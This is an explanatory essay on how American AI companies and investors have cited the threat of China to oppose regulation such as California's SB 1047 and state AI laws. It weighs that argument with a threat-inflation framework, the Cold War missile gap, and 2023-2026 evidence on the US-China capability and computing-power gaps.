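# AI companies' use of the China threat to oppose regulation, and the charge that they inflate it

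## What is the China argument against AI regulation, and what is threat inflation?

In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that asked Californians to oppose SB 1047, a state bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the most expensive AI models. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the site's warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

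The China argument, in its general form, is that government should reject or weaken a rule on American AI companies because the rule would help China overtake the United States. American technology companies and their investors have argued this way since at least 2018, first against rules on privacy and competition and later against rules on AI. Critics reply that the companies exaggerate the danger from China because doing so is good for business. Political scientists call such exaggeration threat inflation, and have done a fair amount of work on how to recognize it.

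People on both sides tend to mix up two questions: whether China is a strong competitor in AI, and whether a given rule would help it. Writing the argument out makes the difference visible. It needs four premises:

1. China is close enough to overtake the United States in AI, and its doing so would be dangerous.
2. The proposed rule would slow American companies materially.
3. Chinese companies would bear no comparable burden.
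4. The harm from the lost speed exceeds the benefit of the rule.

The conclusion can be false even if the first premise is true. Suppose Chinese developers trail American ones by six months, and that their catching up would be a disaster. A law requiring American companies to publish their safety plans might still take only a few days of staff time, far less than the six-month lead, however strong China is. Another rule might delay each release by a month for testing, but apply to every company that sells in the United States, including Chinese ones. Or it might delay only American companies and still be worthwhile, if the testing found a security hole that Chinese hackers would have used to steal the model.

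Even if China is no threat at all, a rule can be bad because it costs too much or covers the wrong companies. Refuting the China argument therefore removes one objection to a rule but doesn't show that the rule is worth having.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Abiri divides the argument a little differently. Abiri accepts that the US and China are rivals, and asks whether a lead won by deregulation would last, whether governance measures hold companies back, and whether racing without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Anyone making the China argument can cite that figure as proof that China is about to overtake the US, but it also suggests that a lead gained by skipping a rule would soon disappear, which weakens the case for skipping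 it. The usual answer is that a short lead could be enough, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, may arrive suddenly, and the first country to have it could gain permanent dominance.

Whether Chinese companies would escape a rule depends partly on how they release their models. American law can reach a Chinese company that sells a chatbot service to Americans. It is much harder to apply to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) anyone can download, run and modify. Companies often call such models "open source." Once an American has downloaded the model to their own computer, the developer in China has no further part in its use, so no regulator can order the developer to switch it off.

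The conclusion also varies. Sometimes it is that legislators should drop a bill. In 2025 it was that federal law should override state law on AI, which is called preemption. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned, as Abiri recounts, that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The ban did not become law.

### The argument from 2017 to 2023

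The 2030 date that recurs in this debate comes from a Chinese government plan. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made it available in English by August 1. China Justice Observer (2017) lists the plan's goals as keeping pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, making a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and leading the world in theory, technology and application by 2030. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) highlighted the phrase that caught American attention, "world's primary AI innovation center." It added that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

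A government's target is good evidence of what it wants but rather weak evidence of what it will achieve. Even so, OpenAI was still invoking the target in its 2025 submission to the Trump administration, where it wrote of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030," a line that Abiri quotes.

At first, AI companies used the China threat mainly to raise money. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that the government should give OpenAI billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

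Mark Zuckerberg used the China argument against regulation as early as April 2018, when he testified before the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He argued that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who work under different rules. During a break, a press photographer captured the notes he had left on the table. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quotes the prepared answer to a question about splitting up the company: "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." The testimony and notes contain early versions of three of the argument's four premises: China is a strong rival, the proposed rule would slow American companies, and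 Chinese companies would not be bound by it. The notes as quoted do not compare these concerns with what a breakup might achieve.

The claim that China leaves its own companies alone proved wrong within a few years. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said people had come to realize that Chinese technology companies "are not going to be broken up." The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, pointed out that within about three years the Chinese government was enforcing antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent and had a growing body of data protection law. The government fined the companies but did not break them up, so Sandberg was literally right, but it was wrong to portray China as a place without regulation.

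The argument spread anyway. In 2021 an industry lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that a set of House antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials then made a similar argument in a letter. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organizations that the big technology companies funded or were linked to. The Biden administration took the opposite view in its July 2021 executive order on competition, which said the country should respond to foreign monopolies by promoting competition at home rather than tolerating domestic monopolies.

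Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." Transformer describes the commission as stacked with industry insiders. After the commission closed that October, Schmidt pursued the same goals through a privately funded body, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

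But the commission recommended more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, not deregulation. Export controls are US limits on selling advanced chips and the machines that make them to China and some other countries. The Biden administration imposed a sweeping set in October 2022. These controls regulate American companies, and the chipmaker Nvidia has called them "misguided." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants them tightened because he fears what China would do with powerful AI. So a person can accept all of the China argument's claims about China and still want more regulation.

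Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, gave the argument its most sweeping form when he wrote in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance." Earlier versions had treated an advantage to China as a drawback to weigh against the benefits of a particular rule. If Chinese dominance is the greatest risk, a safety rule that helps China at all is presumed to do more harm than good, whatever it protects against. The fourth premise then needs almost no separate argument. The case against regulation depends entirely on the size of the threat, which is why the charge of inflating it matters so much.

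### What counts as inflating a threat

Much of the scholarship on threat inflation grew out of the Iraq war. In *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, Thrall and Cramer (2009) define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify." They concede that many scholars, including some contributors to the book, find the definition imperfect.

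The word "attempt" is a problem because it sounds like an accusation of dishonesty, and several of the book's explanations involve none. A leader who cannot read a rival's intentions may plan for the worst in good faith. People also come to believe what suits them, which psychologists call motivated bias, so someone who looks self-serving can sincerely think they are acting for the country. The explanations that start with incentives, including money, come from domestic politics. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper, which treats China as an immense challenge in its own right, argues that definitions of threat inflation fail to distinguish between honest misjudgment, fear that spreads without elites promoting it, and deliberate exaggeration.

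In the broad sense, threat inflation means raising concern about a threat beyond what a disinterested reading of the evidence would justify, whether or not the speaker is sincere. This sense is more practical for judging companies, because outsiders cannot know what an executive believes.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers something closer to a test. The aim is to tell inflation apart from "ordinary conservatism," the habit of a careful analyst who would rather overestimate a danger than miss it. Kaufmann lists four signs and joins them with "or," so one is enough:

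- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would accept as plausible, even allowing for ambiguous evidence;
- a consistent pattern of worst-case assertions on factual questions that have little or nothing to do with each other;
- double standards for evidence, in favor of whatever supports the worst case;
- circular reasoning.

The second sign is suspicious because an honest analyst who looks into ten unrelated questions should find some of the answers reassuring, not all of them alarming. Kaufmann illustrates the fourth with the Bush administration's case against Saddam Hussein, in which officials took his hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions. Kaufmann finds all four signs in the Iraq debate.

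In AI, a double standard might mean taking a Chinese laboratory's test scores at face value while dismissing its complaints about chip shortages as propaganda. A circular argument might be that China must be racing to build AGI because AGI would decide everything, and that AGI must be decisive because China is racing to build it. The comparison between AI companies and the government's case for the Iraq war is imperfect. Kaufmann partly attributes the success of the Iraq claims to the president's control of secret intelligence and authority in foreign policy, and no AI company has either.

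Some scholars doubt that anyone can apply such a test in time. Thrall and Cramer describe the view of realists in international relations, who hold that what looks like inflation is mostly disagreement under uncertainty. In their view, hindsight may show that an estimate was too high, but when a decision has to be made, many readings of a threat are possible, and it is usually impossible to know where the plausible ones end.

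### The missile gap

The standard Cold War case gives that objection some support. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in service sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). By February 1960 the projection for mid-1961 had fallen to 140 to 200 launchers. Then new evidence, much of it from satellite photographs, forced a "sharp downward revision." The September 1961 estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, was 10 to 25 launchers, though Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50.

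Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the real number as four. The United States had put its first ICBM into service in September 1959, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* concludes that the United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviets during the supposed gap.

A good part of the error looks honest. Soviet secrecy was very effective, and according to a draft CIA briefing from February 1961, the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers for deployed missiles at all. The CIA's history blames thin evidence, though the agency was judging its own work. The comparison was also lopsided, because the public debate set the number of missiles the Soviets could build against the number the Americans planned to build, as the Arms Control Association explains. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also boasting that his factories turned out missiles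 "like sausages," but a rival's claims about its strength are poor evidence when it gains from looking strong.

Other people found the gap useful. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, and continued to after the CIA director briefed him on Soviet missiles that July, though the estimates at the time were themselves too high. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, insisted that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, which meant that failing to find missiles was no evidence against their claim.

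The armed services' estimates of Soviet missiles show that a motive to distort an estimate is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove the estimate wrong. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, notes that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to gain by them. In 1960 the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, and a big Soviet force was its best argument for building thousands of its own. The Army and Navy expected about 50, which was more than ten times too high but still the best estimate available. They had a motive too, since they competed with the Air Force for money and a small Soviet force would leave more of it for them. In a chapter reprinted in the book, Fred Kaplan recounts that very few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low figures seriously, in part because the politics behind them seemed so clear.

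Someone with a motive to make a claim might make it whether or not it is true. Suppose an AI company would be equally likely to warn about China if the threat were real and if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the threat is real after hearing the warning equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of those two likelihoods. The ratio is one, so the odds don't change, and the warning is evidence neither for the threat nor against it.

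The same caution applies to critics. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which, under its earlier name of Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research organizations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's chip policy. Financial ties don't make Transformer's history of the China argument or Andreessen's claims about China wrong, but readers need independent evidence for both.

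For the missile gap, that evidence came mostly from satellites. Some of it is easier to get for AI, because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it. But that won't show what a testing rule costs a company in California, or what its competitor in China already spends to comply with Beijing's rules.

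## Which rules have companies opposed by pointing to China, and what did they ask for instead?

### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered only a few companies. It would have applied to models that passed a threshold of computing power and cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (train an existing model further). According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), the final version would have required developers of these models to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms" such as biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, publish a redacted safety protocol, assess each model before releasing it, be able to shut it down while it remained under their control, and hire an outside auditor every year.

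Andreessen Horowitz cited foreign rivals early, at first without naming any. In June 2024 Anjney Midha, a general partner at the firm, said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that "adversarial countries" were not slowing down, and that the bill amounted to "asymmetric warfare against ourselves." Midha wanted the law to target people who misuse models and to impose no liability on those who build them. Midha also wanted the government to spend more on defensive AI.

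The firm, known as a16z, wrote on August 2 to Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill. It warned that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models," so this was the worst time for new burdens (a16z, 2024). It also raised the risk of losing developers to other states and countries, including China, but none of its evidence for this involved China. It cited Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters or built large facilities in states such as Texas and North Carolina, and Apple and Meta, which were withholding some AI products from the European Union. A developer's move from San Francisco to Austin would hurt California without benefiting China. On its campaign website, the firm left out these arguments and told Californians that the bill would let China take the lead.

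OpenAI's letter of August 21 was milder. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, mentioned China only once, in support of regulation. OpenAI (2024) argued that a clear federal framework would help the United States "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China." Kwon's main objection was that the federal government should regulate AI instead of California. He argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow companies down and drive engineers out of California.

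Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, one would give congressional backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would fund AI education. None of them would impose SB 1047's requirements on developers, so OpenAI was asking California to defer to federal rules that did not yet exist.

Wiener had already complained about the lack of federal rules in an August 11 letter to Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman whose objections Kwon would quote ten days later. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data." According to Kohler, Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own.

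Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the warning that companies would leave California a "tired argument." He read the bill as applying to anyone doing business in the state, so leaving would not exempt them. Andreessen Horowitz countered that the text did not tie the bill's duties to doing business in California, and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders. If Wiener was right, a Chinese company with a large enough model and customers in California would have had the same duties as OpenAI, at least on paper. His letter to Lofgren did not discuss China.

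The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29 without citing China as a reason. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also worried about curtailing innovation, but he rejected OpenAI's central point, writing that he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications.

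Newsom's veto message doesn't rely on the China argument, but veto messages don't include everything that influences a governor, and the argument may have had some effect in private. Eight members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, had called it "ill informed."

### Open models

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that SB 1047 favored closed models over open-weight ones. Part of the dispute was over which models the bill's shutdown requirement covered. The firm read it as covering every large model, including copies already on other people's computers, which would make it impossible for developers to comply. Wiener replied that the requirement no longer applied once a model left the developer's possession.

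Some people want American companies to keep their best models closed so that China can't have them. Mark Zuckerberg argued against this in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He said closing models would not work because America's adversaries are good at espionage and a stolen model fits on a thumb drive. He thought the likely result would be that a few big companies and China had the leading models while American startups and universities went without.

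This is a decent argument against relying on secrecy alone, but a weaker one for publishing model weights, because attempts to steal them can fail and better security would make theft harder. OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, instead asked the government in 2025 to help protect model weights from Chinese theft.

The second claim is that if American companies can't release open-weight models, developers in other countries will build on Chinese ones. Midha made a similar argument for "open source collaboration between America and our allies," so that the country would not fall behind its adversaries. Similarly, OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that open models available to developers in friendly countries would strengthen America's advantage. The case for open models did not always rely on China. In its letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz cited its March 2024 filing to a federal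 agency on the benefits of open models, and the benefits it listed were lower barriers to entry, more innovation and competition, democratization and less bias.

Meta later softened its own commitment to open source. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source," citing safety concerns that superintelligence would raise. If the world ends up running on Chinese models because American ones are closed, it doesn't matter whether a law or Meta closed them. So anyone who accepts Zuckerberg's 2025 reason for holding a model back accepts that safety can sometimes outweigh the risk he warned of in 2024.

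### OpenAI's proposals of 2025

The second Trump administration came into office promising American dominance in AI and began preparing an AI Action Plan. On March 13, 2025, OpenAI sent the administration fifteen pages of proposals under the name of Christopher Lehane, its vice president of global affairs. Nearly all of the proposals were framed around China, which had been mentioned only once the previous summer.

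Lehane (2025) began with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had recently released a reasoning model called R1. He considered R1 "at best on par with several" American models. He called it a gauge of the competition and took it as evidence that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing."

He then listed four strategic advantages for China. Two were that, as an authoritarian state, it can marshal data, energy and money quickly, and that it can press poorer countries to adopt its AI through the Belt and Road Initiative, its program for financing infrastructure abroad. The other two were American or European policies.

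Lehane called one of these "regulatory arbitrage." The phrase normally describes a company moving its business to wherever the rules are lightest. Lehane used it to mean that Chinese companies gain an advantage when American states pass AI laws, because those laws are easier to enforce against American companies. He said only that the laws "could" be burdensome and "may" hinder competitiveness. He cited 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year, but that figure counts proposals on any subject related to AI, and he did not estimate what complying with any of them would cost.

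Lehane proposed that companies work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis," sharing what they knew about risks and letting agencies test their models. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from liability. The protection would include preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, and his example was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Lehane conceded in a footnote that only Congress could grant this.

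In August 2024 OpenAI had opposed a state law by asking for federal regulation. Now it wanted exemption from state law in exchange for joining a voluntary partnership. The change of administration partly explains the shift, since a deregulating White House was more likely to grant the second request. But the first request would eventually have made frontier developers answer to a federal regulator, while the second would leave companies that joined with no binding safety rules from either the states or the partnership.

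Lehane was least cautious about the fourth advantage, "copyright arbitrage." AI companies train their models on huge amounts of copyrighted text, which OpenAI maintains is fair use under American law. Lehane argued that Chinese developers would use the same material regardless of the law. If they had it and American companies did not, he said, "the race for AI is effectively over." On this view, authors would gain little from a ban because China probably had their work already. He asked the government to shape international discussions of copyright, stop other countries from imposing their rules on American companies, and weigh in on domestic lawsuits where it saw important principles at risk.

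Lehane also cited the rivalry with China in requests that had little to do with safety or copyright. He wanted tax credits and loans for data centers, exemptions from environmental review "given the global competition for AI leadership," and quicker security clearances for AI laboratories. He also wanted the government to act against China by keeping strict export controls on advanced chips and coordinating a global ban on Huawei's. OpenAI was therefore asking for fewer obligations at home, but also for public help with its costs and restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

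Five months later, Lehane wrote to Newsom as California's legislators were again considering rules for frontier models. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), he proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code. Lehane noted that the code contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

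In March he had complained that some state bills copied European regulation, but in August he offered a European code as a substitute for state regulation. He still used the China argument, writing that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from rules that burdened American companies. But he now described that burden mostly as duplication and inconsistency. A company that accepts the European requirements can't easily argue that matching ones in California would make it lose the AI race to China.

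His proposal also did more than avoid duplication. It would treat developers as compliant if they signed the code or entered into the federal agreement. OpenAI's own agreement was for evaluations of capabilities related to national security, which would not necessarily tell the public anything. SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener got through the legislature the next month and Newsom signed, was mainly about disclosure. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, explains that it makes the largest AI companies publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

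### The moratorium and the campaign money

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which went further than anything Lehane had proposed. He had suggested preempting one kind of state law for companies that joined a federal program, while the House bill required nothing of companies in return. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. Despite the warnings about China, even Republicans who accepted that there was a race voted to remove it.

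The White House then pursued part of the same goal without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law on its own, as OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote, and states kept legislating. By 2026 New York and Illinois also had frontier safety laws. Their sponsors appear with Senator Scott Wiener in his office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

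The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Facebook helped to launch in 2020, argued that antitrust bills would strengthen Chinese rivals. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a much larger effort aimed at elections, a $100 million network of super PACs called Leading the Future, which planned to support friendly candidates of both parties. According to Fortune (2025), the network promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority," stifle innovation, or make AI's benefits harder to obtain.

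Campaign advertisements could invoke China without mentioning the rule in dispute. Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, a Leading the Future affiliate called American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. It praised his support for investing in technology in Texas to "defeat China." The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit mention of AI in it, so a voter could watch it without learning that its sponsors had views on AI safety laws. Gober won the nomination.

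WIRED reported in May 2026 that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the same network, was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign encouraged them to talk about the dangers that Chinese progress posed to jobs, data privacy and national security in the United States. The campaign thus linked China to two concerns, jobs and privacy, that critics of AI often raise as reasons to regulate American companies.

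### The reversal of 2026

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement published on July 28, 2026, that asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

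The signatories still worried about competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that no laboratory felt able to slow down alone, so the statement called for an international framework. This is another possible answer to the China argument's third premise, that Chinese companies would bear no comparable burden. Instead of dropping the rule, a country could try to get China to accept a similar one. China might not agree, but the signatories were at least treating its freedom from the rule as negotiable.

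On September 12 Amodei published an essay proposing a slowdown and more safety measures, and the four biggest American laboratories endorsed slowing. The resistance now came from politicians. The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed what he called an emergency moratorium, meaning a halt to AI development, not the 2025 ban on state laws. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026).

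Johnson's remark was about a moratorium, and on NBC the same day he accepted that the country needed "some guardrails," as long as it did not lose its edge over China. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) overstated the remark by presenting it as a warning about what would happen if the government began to regulate AI at all.

Johnson had other reasons too, according to Phifer (2026) in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. He thought that the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be and that Congress knew less about the technology than they did. He wanted the companies to take the lead and pointed out that they could halt their work at any time. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, likewise told the laboratories to pace development on their own. But Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in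 the House, wanted Congress to act at once.

Johnson and Sacks were recommending that the companies slow down voluntarily, the one course the laboratories had said they could not take. If each company fears that slowing down alone will hand the lead to a rival, permission to do so changes nothing, whether the rival is in Hangzhou or San Francisco. Johnson proposed a meeting between the companies, Congress and the president, which took place at the White House on September 29. Afterward, he predicted that it would go down as one of the most historic gatherings ever held, according to his office's *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026).

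## Would regulating American AI companies give China the lead?

### How close China is

Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability. The gap ranged from four months to 14, so on this measure it was never two years. This weakens a reply that people who doubted the China argument could make in 2023, that Chinese language models were years behind. At the time, Chinese researchers were privately telling American analysts that the lag was two or three years, perhaps more, and some critics compared the alarm to the missile gap.

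Other estimates for 2026 differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, calls the gap "effectively closed," with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, a record low, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent, also a record low. The 6 percent in June couldn't be a record low on the same measure that gave 2.7 percent in March.

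Some of the percentages mean very little. The earlier Stanford figures that Abiri cites came from the Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. It rates models on the Elo scale, where only the difference between two ratings matters. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage gap without changing any model. In March the top Anthropic model had 1,503 points and the top Alibaba model had 1,449. By the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer the Anthropic model's answer about 58 percent of the time, a modest advantage. Stanford HAI also warns that a high Arena rank may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

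Harder tests show a bigger gap between American and Chinese models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, assuming that the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two. By these estimates, the odds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve a given task were more than twelve times DeepSeek's.

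The two models scored almost the same on a well-known type of mathematics contest, at 100 and 97 percent. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek 44. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests, or those tests may have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but unlike DeepSeek, it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

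The same thing happened in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to weeks. Four days later, Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2 percent on British and American hacking tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

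Even a gap measured in months depends on how it is calculated. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can count from the American model scoring just above it, from the one just below, or between smooth lines drawn through all the scores. The first two methods err in opposite directions. By December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) was reporting a lag of 93 days behind one American model, although the new Kimi still trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points on a separate index.

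China is probably several months behind on difficult work and closer on everyday use, but it is much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs of the cooling equipment at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power its chips could draw. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales and estimated that the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centers, and it has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 12 percent at the top of the range.

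About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). China is short of chips, but not of data centers. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States.

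Washington could change that quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the export controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. A state disclosure law is unlikely to help Chinese AI as much.

The first premise also assumes that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, which depends partly on what China wants. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to make use of AI, from chips through to applications, rather than to reach AGI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 fits this description. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) quotes the plan's call for "a thriving open-source ecosystem" and finds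 that Chinese policy documents connect openness with technical standards and self-reliance. Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government. But if the contest is mainly over who puts AI to work in factories and offices, a safety rule for a handful of frontier models would have little effect on it.

### What a rule would cost in time

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, which doesn't stop anyone from training a model. Suppose that complying took twenty people at $500,000 a year each. That $10 million would be a tenth of the $100 million training cost that SB 1047 used as its threshold, and less than a hundredth of one percent of the $109 billion that, by Abiri's figures, private investors put into American AI in 2024. The staffing numbers are invented, but the real ones would have to be much higher for money to be the problem.

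OpenAI's decision to sign the European Union's code of practice also suggests that regulation need not give China the lead. A company would be unlikely to volunteer for requirements that it expected to make it fall behind, though OpenAI also had European customers to think about.

Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds companies up. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 percent. A British "sandbox," in which financial firms test new products under a regulator's eye, cut the time to authorization by 40 percent. Neither is much like a safety law for frontier models. IBM was also describing its own data program, and the sandbox firms may have been better to begin with, since they had to apply and be accepted. Abiri also credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. Because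 BYD is Chinese, that example may not fully reassure American readers.

In Abiri's pharmaceutical example, the median review time at the Food and Drug Administration fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed drug approval. This is decent evidence that clear procedures and a well-funded regulator save time. But 9.9 months is still longer than the average American lead in AI, so the China argument's second premise would be true if Congress required that sort of approval for every frontier model.

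Abiri accepts that bad regulation can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank banking law, which added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and fell hardest on small ones. But Abiri follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford in blaming Europe's weak technology sector mostly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets, rather than on the digital regulation that usually gets the blame. Bradford does accept that such regulation imposes real costs, especially on smaller firms.

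The form of a delay matters as much as its length. Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead, both countries otherwise advance at the same speed, and a rule affects only American companies. The table shows the American lead in months of normal progress.

| Rule | Lead after one year | Lead after three years | Lead gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7 | 7 | never |
| One 60-day delay | 5 | 5 | never |
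| Permanent 5% slowdown | 6.4 | 5.2 | 140 months |
| Two idle months after every six months of work | 5 | China leads by 1 | 31 months |

The single delay looks worse at first than the 5 percent slowdown because it takes two months off the lead at once. The slowdown takes 40 months to do the same, and nearly twelve years to use up the lead. The last rule is the most worrying, because a company that is idle for two months in every eight works at three-quarters speed.

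But if a company can start on its next model while testers examine the finished one, it loses two months only once, as in the second row. Delaying release therefore sets a company back much less than halting training, even if both last the same number of days.

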